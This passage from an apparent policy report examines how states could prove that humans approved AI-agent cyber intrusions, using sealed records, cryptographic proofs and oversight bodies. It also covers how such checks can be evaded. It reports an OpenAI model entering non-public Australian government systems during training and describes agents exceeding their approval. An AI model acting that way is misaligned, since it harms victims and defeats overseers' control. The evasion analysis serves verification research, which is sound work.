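Every check exposes some of the records. Opening 60 of 1,024 records exposes about 6 percent of them, but the share is much higher in a small campaign. If 3 of the 68 decisions in the invented campaign lacked a valid signature, a checker would have to open 43 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A state might let its own inspector see that much, but it would be unlikely to let a rival do so.

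### Sealed engagement records for autonomous weapons

The idea of sealing evidence of human control is older than AI agents. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, considered a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. A remotely controlled weapon might need only new software or a different setting to become autonomous. They thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon had no autonomous option, and far too intrusive to try. They proposed checking after an attack whether a person had controlled it.

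In their design, the state would keep a detailed record of each attack, which could include what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. A "glass box", a device whose workings are public, would store a hash of the record and the time of the command to attack. Inspectors from a treaty organization would collect the hashes periodically. If an attack seemed suspicious, the organization could ask for its record and compare it with the hash, and the state could choose which verified details to reveal.

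A second glass box on the weapon would detect a launch or a shot, record the time, and receive the code from the operator's console. The command could have caused the shot only if the console's recorded time came before the weapon's.

The console half of this design would work almost unchanged for intrusions, since an official's approval is easier to record than a battle. The weapon half would need more change, because a sensor can detect a missile launch, while a state can run an agent from any rented server and never connect it to a glass box. Gubrud and Altmann would also register every remotely operated weapon, but anyone can copy software, so nobody can keep a reliable register of it.

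In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann call their design a conceptual sketch and do not expect records to be enough by themselves. They pair records with routine inspections of the places where states develop, test and store weapons, and with national intelligence, which they expect to reveal any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat. A small team with a few AI agents on rented servers would be much harder for intelligence services to notice than a weapons factory.

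Brömme's proposal of September 2026, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, applies a similar method to companies that use AI agents. A company would keep its approval requests and decisions private and publish only the top code of a Merkle tree. High-risk events, such as human approvals, might each need their own code immediately. The proposal includes no test of the design's performance or security, so it does not show that the method would work in a large organization, let alone a secret one.

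### Proving non-involvement in a cyberattack

Reinhold (2018), in *Rethinking the Attribution Problem*, proposed that a falsely accused state could offer a "plausible proof of non-involvement" as an alternative to finding the attacker. Reinhold and Reuter (2023) developed the idea further in *Preventing the escalation of cyber conflicts*, where they discuss a 2017 attempt to sabotage a Saudi petrochemical plant and a 2015 attack that cut off electricity in Ukraine. In both cases, suspicion quickly fell on a hostile neighbor while the technical evidence was still ambiguous.

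One proposal is for states to log the connections that pass through the outermost gateways of their military and intelligence networks. The log would record when each connection opened and closed, its source and destination, and how much data it carried, but not the content. Each entry would be cryptographically tied to the earlier ones. The log would also include a code for the logging rules, so that a secret change to the rules would show.

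The state would keep the log and decide what to release. If another government accused it of an attack, the state could hand over the entries for that period, with addresses shortened to hide individual machines. The accuser or a neutral body, such as a UN institution, would check the entries for connections to the victim or to servers the attacker had used.

How long to keep the log depends on how long intrusions go unnoticed. Reinhold and Reuter cite estimates by the security company Mandiant that the average was 146 days in 2016 and 56 days in 2019. A state would need to keep its log for much longer to answer accusations about intrusions like the Chinese ones that lasted at least five years in American infrastructure.

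Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that a state could cheat by using hackers outside the logged networks or by leaving out a gateway. Leaving out a connection is risky because the victim's own log may contain it, which would give the accuser evidence of both the attack and the lie. An honest log is also risky because it could reveal an operation against a third country. They describe their proposal as a theoretical concept and recommend building a prototype and running simulations next. Reinhold's dissertation includes the proposal among several proof-of-concept measures for arms control in cyberspace.

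The gateway log could strengthen the approval records, although it does not show who approved anything. If every outgoing connection to a foreign target had to match an approval, a checker could draw the random sample from the log instead of from a list the operators wrote. The log would still miss the many operations that start outside the state's networks.

A state that did not carry out an attack gains by opening its log, but a state that carried out an approved intrusion gains much less by opening the approval, because it would be confessing. It might still do so in a crisis, when silence is more dangerous. If a rival found an agent in its electricity network and feared an attack, a sealed approval that allowed only reading could support the claim that the agent was spying.

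### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A state could use one to show that a campaign had stayed within its limit of 12 additional organizations without giving the actual number or the names. It could also show that one of three authorized officials had signed an approval without revealing which.

Some of these proofs now take little computation. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proves to another that a client's order is below a limit without disclosing the amount. The test of 12 organizations has the same mathematical form as this order-limit test. On one ordinary processor core, each order-limit proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check, and is 608 bytes long. At that rate, a state could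 create 1,024 proofs in about six seconds.

The prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández is closer to an approval. It proves that an agent's plan satisfies a policy while hiding some of the facts that the policy depends on. Each proof applies to one agent, one plan and a limited period, so nobody can reuse it. The prototype needs a trusted setup, a one-time procedure that generates the keys, and anyone who secretly kept certain values from it could forge proofs. Two rival states would have to agree on who ran it. A future quantum computer could also break the system, and governments may want to rely on the evidence decades later.

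Gopalakrishna points out that all such proofs cover only the value someone committed to, which may differ from the value in the original record. If an officer enters "trade ministry" while the agent is in the central bank, the state can still produce a valid proof about the trade ministry.

A possible remedy is a secure hardware enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement identifying that program. Gopalakrishna's design ties this statement to the proof so that nobody can replace one without the other. The test used a mock signing authority, so it shows that the procedure works but not that it is secure. Real hardware would add several kilobytes to each proof, and the state would have to register the program again after every update. Even then, the signed statement would show which program handled the data, but not whether the data were true.

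Proving that an AI model itself computed its output correctly takes far more computing. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes of proving for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If each of the campaign's 40 agents took three significant steps an hour, proving them at that rate would require 30 hours of computing for every hour of the operation. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) adds that even a correctly computed answer can be false. A human-control rule does not need these proofs, because it concerns the official's decision and not the model's reasoning.

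A different kind of proof could reduce the problem of confession. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes proofs that only one named auditor can check. Nobody else can tell a real proof from a simulated one, so the auditor cannot pass it on as evidence. The proofs are designed to check whether an agent's outputs match those of its declared model, but the principle would suit approvals. An auditor could confirm that an official had approved an intrusion without being able to prove it to a newspaper or a court, though the auditor could still tell them what it had learned.

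### What the records leave out

Even a genuine, correctly dated signature does not show that the signer thought about the request. It looks the same whether the signer spent an hour or two seconds on the decision, so an inspector would still have to plant false requests and see who approves them.

The records can also reveal more than the state intends. Gopalakrishna notes that even when the amounts are hidden, an observer who sees a burst of limit checks can tell that someone is trading. If a state published a new code whenever an official signed an approval, a rival could watch for a surge before a crisis. Figuera's log would encrypt the details of each action, but anyone could still see which service had signed the record.

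A state could hide the timing by publishing one code every hour, even when nobody had approved anything. Over 90 days this would produce 2,160 codes, or about 69 kilobytes. Agents would wait up to an hour after each approval before acting. This delay would rarely matter for spying but could matter a great deal in war. To hide the volume, the state could add blank entries to bring every hourly set to 1,024.

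However, the blanks would make random checks nearly useless, because the campaign's 68 real decisions would be scattered among more than 2.2 million entries. A sample of 60 would almost certainly contain only blanks. The state would have to tell the checker privately which entries were real, and let the checker open some of the supposed blanks to confirm they were empty.

The most serious limit is the completeness problem, the difficulty of showing that the records a state presents cover every operation and not only the presentable ones. In a simple version that Figuera describes, the operator of a log that holds 20 matching records might return only ten, and all ten would pass every cryptographic test. A checker can reduce this risk by downloading the whole log or comparing several independent logs, but neither step helps if nobody recorded the action. Figuera notes that an agent that did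 nothing then looks the same as one that acted off the record.

*Agent Authenticator* narrows the gap with a signed heartbeat, a regular signal that the recorder is still running. Someone who controls the computer can switch the recorder off, but the missing signals leave a provable break in the record. This would help a government catch a unit that disabled its recorder, but it would not help anyone catch a government that ran a second group of agents with no recorder.

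Brömme observes that a monitor can check whether records are complete only if an independent source shows which events to expect. Figuera's system provides such a source by having the service that receives an agent's request sign a record of it. This takes under half a millisecond of computing per request, but no services had adopted the system when Figuera described it in May 2026. In an intrusion, the service that receives the request belongs to the victim, who does not know there is anything to sign. The victim becomes an independent source only after discovering the intrusion and tracing it to the right state.

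Suppose a state runs 100 operations and leaves ten of them out of its records. If victims discover and correctly trace one operation in five, there is an 89 percent chance that they find at least one of the ten. But the state would probably take the most care with the operations it wanted to hide. If victims traced only one in 50 of those, the chance would fall to 18 percent, and the state could still deny that an operation they traced was its own.

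## Who could check the records, and whether a rival would believe them

Victims seldom know they have anything to report, so anyone who checks a state's records depends on what the state is willing to show. A state can show its own judges and inspectors nearly everything. It can show allies and neutral experts how its approvals work, but it will want to show a rival almost nothing. The rule should reassure the rival, but the rival has little reason to trust the state's judges and inspectors, who see the most.

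### Overseers at home

Some countries already have independent bodies that can stop their own spies from hacking a target. Britain requires a "double lock" for its most intrusive surveillance powers, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 31st March 2025* (2025). A Secretary of State must approve the warrant, and then a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it. The agency must be able to show that using the power is necessary and proportionate.

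The judges work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office, IPCO, also inspects agencies afterwards. According to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), IPCO authorized more than 300,000 applications and warrants that year, including routine requests for communications data, and carried out 393 inspections. It oversees about 600 public bodies and reviews how GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, handles the software flaws it discovers.

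The report also describes how the Foreign Secretary refused in 2023 to show the Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The Commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024. Anyone checking agent-run intrusions would need the same right to see documents, because otherwise a minister could withhold any record that lacks an approval.

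IPCO's remit covers some military work, because intelligence law applies to the National Cyber Force. But the hacking warrants that need a judge's approval are for obtaining information, so they suit spying better than sabotage. For an operation that damages equipment abroad, a minister can use an older law, the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which does not require a judge's approval beforehand. An attack by the armed forces in wartime might not rely on either the warrants or the 1994 Act. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* also mentions concerns that ministers had too little oversight when law enforcement agencies hacked equipment overseas, which new guidance now addresses.

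The Commissioner has defined which uses of AI fall within his oversight, and inspectors now use a framework to identify them. This would help an inspector notice that an agency had given hacking work to an AI agent, but it does not settle which decisions the agent may make.

The Dutch system is closer to a human-control rule. Before the civilian or military intelligence service can use a special power such as hacking, the responsible minister must approve it and a three-member committee, the TIB, must find that approval lawful. Two members have judicial experience and the third is a technical expert. The committee checks whether the operation is necessary, proportionate and as targeted as possible, whether a milder method would work, and whether the request meets the formal requirements. An approval usually lasts three months, and the committee reviews every renewal.

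In 2025 the Dutch committee judged 4,615 requests and found 206 of them, or 4.5 percent, unlawful. The services corrected and resubmitted nearly 70 percent of those, and the committee then allowed them, leaving 60 that it never allowed. It dealt with about 96 percent of all requests within a week of the minister's decision. If the invented campaign ran all year, its 68 decisions every 90 days would come to about 276 a year, adding 6 percent to the committee's caseload. Independent review of every new organization therefore looks feasible for a few campaigns, though probably not for dozens.

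Some of the committee's objections concern choices that a human-control rule would reserve for people. The services often wanted to hack people or companies that were not a threat but might hold information about someone who was. The email company in the trade example would be such a target. The committee sets a higher standard for these cases, and some requests did not meet it. It also rejected a hacking request from the military service because the request left out technical risks that the committee already knew about. A request to use an AI agent would raise the same issue, since the agent might leave its scope, which is a technical risk. But the five tests don't cover whether a person or an agent will do the hacking.

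In urgent cases, the Dutch system also lets a minister give permission orally and the service start at once, with the committee's review to follow. The services did this in 2.9 percent of cases. If the committee later finds the permission unlawful, the service must destroy everything it collected. This remedy works for stolen data but would not undo damage to a power station. Since July 2024, a temporary law on investigations into countries with offensive cyber programs has also removed the committee's advance check for some powers. A second body supervises the use of those powers during and after the operation and can make binding decisions. This supervision can stop an agent that has gone too far, but it cannot confirm a new target before the agent enters it.

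The committee oversees the military intelligence service but not cyberattacks that the armed forces carry out under a military mandate. Its 2025 report has a secret annex on strategic operations, which only the parliamentary committee for the intelligence services may read.

A rival government would probably dismiss an overseer that the state appointed. Still, the published record has some value as evidence, because a body that existed only for show would be unlikely to reject 206 requests or demand documents from a Foreign Secretary. The Dutch defense minister took the committee to the country's highest administrative court over one rejection and won. These disputes suggest that the approvals constrain the services, but they do not show that every operation reaches the overseer. Most states that run cyber operations have no comparable record.

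### What a visitor could see

An ally or a neutral expert with a security clearance could check how approval works without learning whom the state is hacking. The state would run the approval system on a simulated network with invented organizations. The visitor would watch an agent request approval to enter a new organization's systems, and would see what the approver sees and what happens when nobody answers. The visitor could also bring false requests, like those an inspector would plant, and ask to watch a recall drill.

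Training records and staffing figures would also help. Suppose a unit reports 6,000 requests in a month and employs three approvers, who each work 20 eight-hour days. Together they have 28,800 minutes, or at most 4.8 minutes per request. If the unit claims that its approvers normally spend ten minutes on each request, either the claim or one of the figures is wrong. The visitor would learn this without seeing any targets, although the number of requests would reveal something about the scale of the state's spying.

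Allies have reason to ask about the records, because another state's agents may pass through their networks or disrupt one of their operations. They also have some leverage, since they can withhold intelligence or access. Under a related NATO arrangement, members offer cyber effects to the alliance but keep control of the tools and the details of how they work. An ally that contributes to such an operation could reasonably ask the other members how they approve targets. But a rival would trust an ally's assurance little more than the state's own.

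The rival would find a neutral expert more credible, but the state would show a neutral expert less. Any visitor would also be seeing a demonstration. The unit might use the approval system for guests and a looser configuration for real work, and an afternoon's tour would not reveal the difference. A visitor could partly address this by checking whether the code that identifies the demonstration software matches the code that secure hardware reports from the machines in daily use, but this would cover only the machines the state admits to having.

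### How arms inspectors confirmed a fact without learning the design

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, because a warhead's shape and contents are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count the warheads on it. The host first covered the warheads, so inspectors could see how many there were but not what they looked like. These inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

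In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency sought a way to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium. Detailed radiation measurements would have disclosed design secrets, so engineers put the measuring equipment behind an "information barrier". A computer analyzed the readings inside the barrier, and the inspector saw only a green or red light for each agreed question, such as whether the plutonium exceeded a certain mass. The engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the three parties never put the system into use.

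Britain and Norway later tested whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such checks. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegian officials played the nuclear-armed host and British officials played the inspectors, with a radioactive source standing in for the warhead. One difficulty was that each side had to trust equipment the other might have altered. A common solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart.

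An information barrier for intrusions could be a computer that neither side can alter alone. It would read the state's approvals and its record of agents' actions, and show a green light if each entry into a new organization had been approved beforehand. The inspector would learn no names. The device could use the sealed records and random checks already described, and its calculation would be far simpler than analyzing plutonium.

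The weakness is that the host decides what goes into the box. A nuclear inspector can choose which missile to examine and knows roughly how many there are, because satellites can count the silos. With intrusions, the host supplies both the list of operations and the records, so a green light means only that the listed operations had approvals. Arms control has good methods for hiding the details of a known object, but much less to offer when inspectors don't know how many objects there are.

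### When a victim asks for the approval

A victim can supply independent evidence, as satellites do for arms inspectors, at least for one operation. In the invented campaign, the agents enter an electricity company only to reach somewhere else. Suppose the company's engineers find them. The company's government, B, gives a neutral body the date of the first entry, the machines affected and the address the connections came from. B accuses the attacking state, A, and asks to see the approval. Under the middle line, A should have a sealed record naming the company, with a code that A published before the first entry.

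If A opens the record, the neutral body can confirm that an official approved the entry in time and that the approval allowed the agents to pass through without changing anything. This is useful to B, which may have feared that A was preparing a blackout. But B also learns for certain that A was behind the intrusion. It will search every organization connected to the company, and may find the agents elsewhere. If B holds, as France does, that such an intrusion can violate its sovereignty, A has given it a signed admission that it can use to justify retaliation or sanctions.

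If A denies responsibility, the dispute returns to attribution, which means establishing who was behind an intrusion. The table lists what may have happened and what A would probably reply.

| What happened | What an honest answer would reveal | A's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| An official approved the entry | The operation and its purpose | Denial or silence, unless B seems ready to treat it as an attack |
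| The agent entered without approval, and A's records show it | The operation and the breach of the rule | Denial, or in a crisis an admission that the agent made a mistake |
| A unit kept the operation off the records | Nothing, because a search finds no record | Denial, which may be sincere |
| Another state did it | That A has no record of it | Denial |

Since every row can end in a denial, B learns very little from a denial. Suppose B initially believed there was a 70 percent chance that A was responsible. If a responsible state denies it 95 percent of the time and an innocent state always denies it, the chance after A's denial is still 69 percent. The denial also doesn't help B learn whether a person approved the entry.

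Cryptography could let A answer without admitting anything. A could prove to the neutral body that the company either does not appear in A's record of actions or appears there with a valid approval, without revealing which. A would pass this test if it had approved the operation, if it had nothing to do with the intrusion, or if it had kept the operation off its records. It would fail only if it had recorded an unapproved intrusion and then agreed to be tested on it. A's own inspector general might find such a case, but a rival would gain almost nothing from the proof. This is the completeness problem again, and removing the admission makes it worse, because B can no longer compare A's answer with what B found.

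Selective answers also leak information. Suppose B sends A ten challenges, some based on real traces and some only to see how A responds. If A truthfully denies eight and refuses to answer two, B can guess from the two refusals where A's agents are. To prevent this, A has to treat all challenges alike, and the simplest way is to refuse to answer any of them. The CIA has long responded similarly to some requests for documents, neither confirming nor denying that the documents exist.

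Once a state opens some of its records, others will also expect it to continue. If A opened the approvals for four intrusions and refused to open a fifth, B would suspect that the fifth intrusion had no approval. An official who foresaw this would advise against opening the first. Challenges also have a drawback for B, because they reveal to A's operators that B has found them, when B might prefer to watch them quietly.

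Experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that governments may seldom use such a procedure. Any member may demand an inspection at short notice almost anywhere in another member's territory, and the host may cover equipment and switch off computers before the inspectors come in. No member demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A common explanation is that finding nothing embarrasses the member that demanded the inspection. B would run a greater risk of embarrassment, because it would normally find nothing.

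Even a state that answered honestly would prove little about its other operations. In the invented campaign, defenders find the agents in three of the 42 organizations. Suppose A had skipped approval for ten of the 42 and had to open its record whenever a victim asked. If the discoveries were random, there would be a 43 percent chance that all three entries had been approved. A could easily appear to have followed the rule despite breaking it for almost a quarter of its targets.

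The admission problem is smallest when B already knows who is responsible and fears something worse than spying, because A has little left to deny. A could then give B the record privately, with a proof that only B can verify. The challenge procedure would therefore work for calming a crisis that both governments wanted to end, but it would probably fail as a routine test of compliance.

### What the traces can show

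B's investigators may be able to tell from an intrusion's speed, and from mistakes such as made-up passwords, that an agent did the work, but these traces are not evidence of whether an official chose the target. GTG-1002's agent worked far faster than a human hacker, but a person approved its break-ins.

Pauses are a more promising clue. If an agent stops before entering each new organization and continues only during office hours in A's capital, somebody may be answering its requests. But it may also pause because its connection failed, its makers told it to work slowly to avoid notice, or it is waiting for A's hourly code to appear in a public log. An agent with a list of approved targets would not pause at all. A careful state could also fake pauses with a few lines of code.

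A pause before an entry is only weak evidence that the entry was approved. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of approved entries and 40 percent of unapproved ones follow a pause of about 40 minutes. If B sees such a pause, and had thought beforehand that the entry was equally likely to be approved or unapproved, it should now put the chance of approval at 60 percent. That is too weak to justify either an accusation or an apology.

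The choice of victim is weak evidence of whether an official approved the target. An agent in a kindergarten's network could be there by accident, but an official may have approved the intrusion, since operators use poorly defended organizations to reach other targets. An agent that understands its goal can also pick a foreign ministry by itself, so a well-chosen target doesn't show that a person chose it.

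The target of an intrusion can be misleading about who was behind it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A health ministry that found only the traces could reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service, although no state was involved. The evidence of what the model had been doing came from OpenAI itself.

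If the agent runs inside the victim's network, as ECHOTRIBBLE's would, the defenders may capture a copy, although agents that delete themselves would often leave nothing to capture. From a copy, the defenders could read the agent's instructions, its list of permitted networks and its expiry date, which are far better evidence than its behavior. A short list and a date that has not passed would suggest that somebody set limits on the agent, but the copy would not show who did so or whether they had the authority. A could also have each agent carry its approval code, which B could match with the codes A had published. But any match would identify A as the attacker, so a state that wanted to stay hidden would leave the code out.

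### Published doctrine and declared prohibitions

Even if a rival cannot check individual approvals, a state can publish its rules, as Britain did for the National Cyber Force in 2023. A similar document on agents could specify which decisions people must make, what an agent does when it loses contact, and how many organizations one approval may cover, all without exposing any operation.

Doctrine is weak evidence because a state can write one thing and do another, or quietly change the text, as the Pentagon did with its targeting doctrine in April 2026. But it gives insiders, legislators and courts a standard to hold the government to. An officer ordered to let agents choose their own targets can point to the published rule, and an inspector can report the breach. This matters most where such people can speak without losing their jobs or liberty, so American or British doctrine should reassure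 Beijing somewhat more than Chinese doctrine reassures Washington, though Chinese officials may not see it that way.

Declared prohibitions, such as the ban on agents in nuclear command systems that Ee and colleagues propose, are more useful to a rival, because the rival can sometimes see a breach. B would still have to show that the intruder was an agent and that it belonged to A. With a ban on all intrusions into these systems, B would not have to prove that an agent was involved, but governments would probably refuse because they want to spy on their rivals' nuclear forces. They would give up little by promising that neither people nor agents will ever alter anything in a hospital, since few governments would defend the right to do so.

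These promises still depend on attribution, and they protect only the listed places, so a state could keep all of them while its agents chose every other target. They are worth making anyway, because a mistake about who approved an intrusion would be most dangerous in those places.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House and the Chinese State Council, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

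Neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in talks before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes, by 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

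Experts have suggested what could trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

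If both governments applied Triolo's trigger literally, it would cover every agent-run intrusion, including their own spying. They would almost certainly exclude that spying. He also says each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Those reports would cover a company's training accident, like the one in Australia, but not an agent that the NSA or the Ministry of State Security had deliberately deployed.

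The channel could still help with one kind of state operation, in which an agent exceeds its approval and the government that sent it finds out first. A could warn B that its agent had reached the controls of a power plant by mistake, and tell B how to block it. The warning would also admit the intrusion, and B would have to decide whether to believe it was a mistake. A sealed approval would support A's claim, as would A's help in removing the agent.

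A state that disabled the plant deliberately could also send the same message an hour later and claim the damage was an accident. To discourage this, the two governments could agree that a warning does not reduce the sender's responsibility for the damage, in line with the strict liability that Ee and colleagues want states to consider.

According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, a technical event could look like an attack. The dialogue could work on both before either country has an incident to admit. Liao told VOA that there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials from both countries could write some together, such as one in which an agent enters a power company's network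 to spy and trips a breaker, and agree on what the first message should contain.

The November meetings added political support but little detail. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent listed human authority over consequential decisions among the topics he expected the American side to raise, but China's public summary did not mention that topic. The summit produced the unwritten understanding on military decisions and Trump's undefined "joint guardrails". The Chinese account of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange that the dialogue was due to hold that month.

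American policy also limits what the dialogue could become. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said it must not drift toward global governance. An international body with the power to inspect approval records would probably count as global governance. Chan expects cooperation to start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

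In separate military talks, defense officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*, the Pentagon said they had considered additional channels and faster exchange of information but named no specific agreements. That account calls it the working group's first meeting, while *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls it the fourth.

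The Shanghai talks offer a model for an annual review of agent incidents. The two navies met there in November to review the year's compliance with their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. When two warships pass too close, both crews see it and both navies have recordings, so neither side can leave it out of the review. But in most intrusions only one side knows about it, so a yearly meeting could discuss the few cases that became public, and perhaps the accidents that each side chose to report.

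Past channels have also closed during crises. Beijing suspended its hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to reopen it in November 2023, but UA.News reports that they have made only limited use of it since. Triolo thinks an AI incident channel could stay useful in tense periods if it protects sensitive information well. The two governments could make it more durable by leaving it to technical staff who test it every week and have standing permission to send warnings. Staff could then tell the other side that an agent is loose in its power grid without first having to reach a minister.
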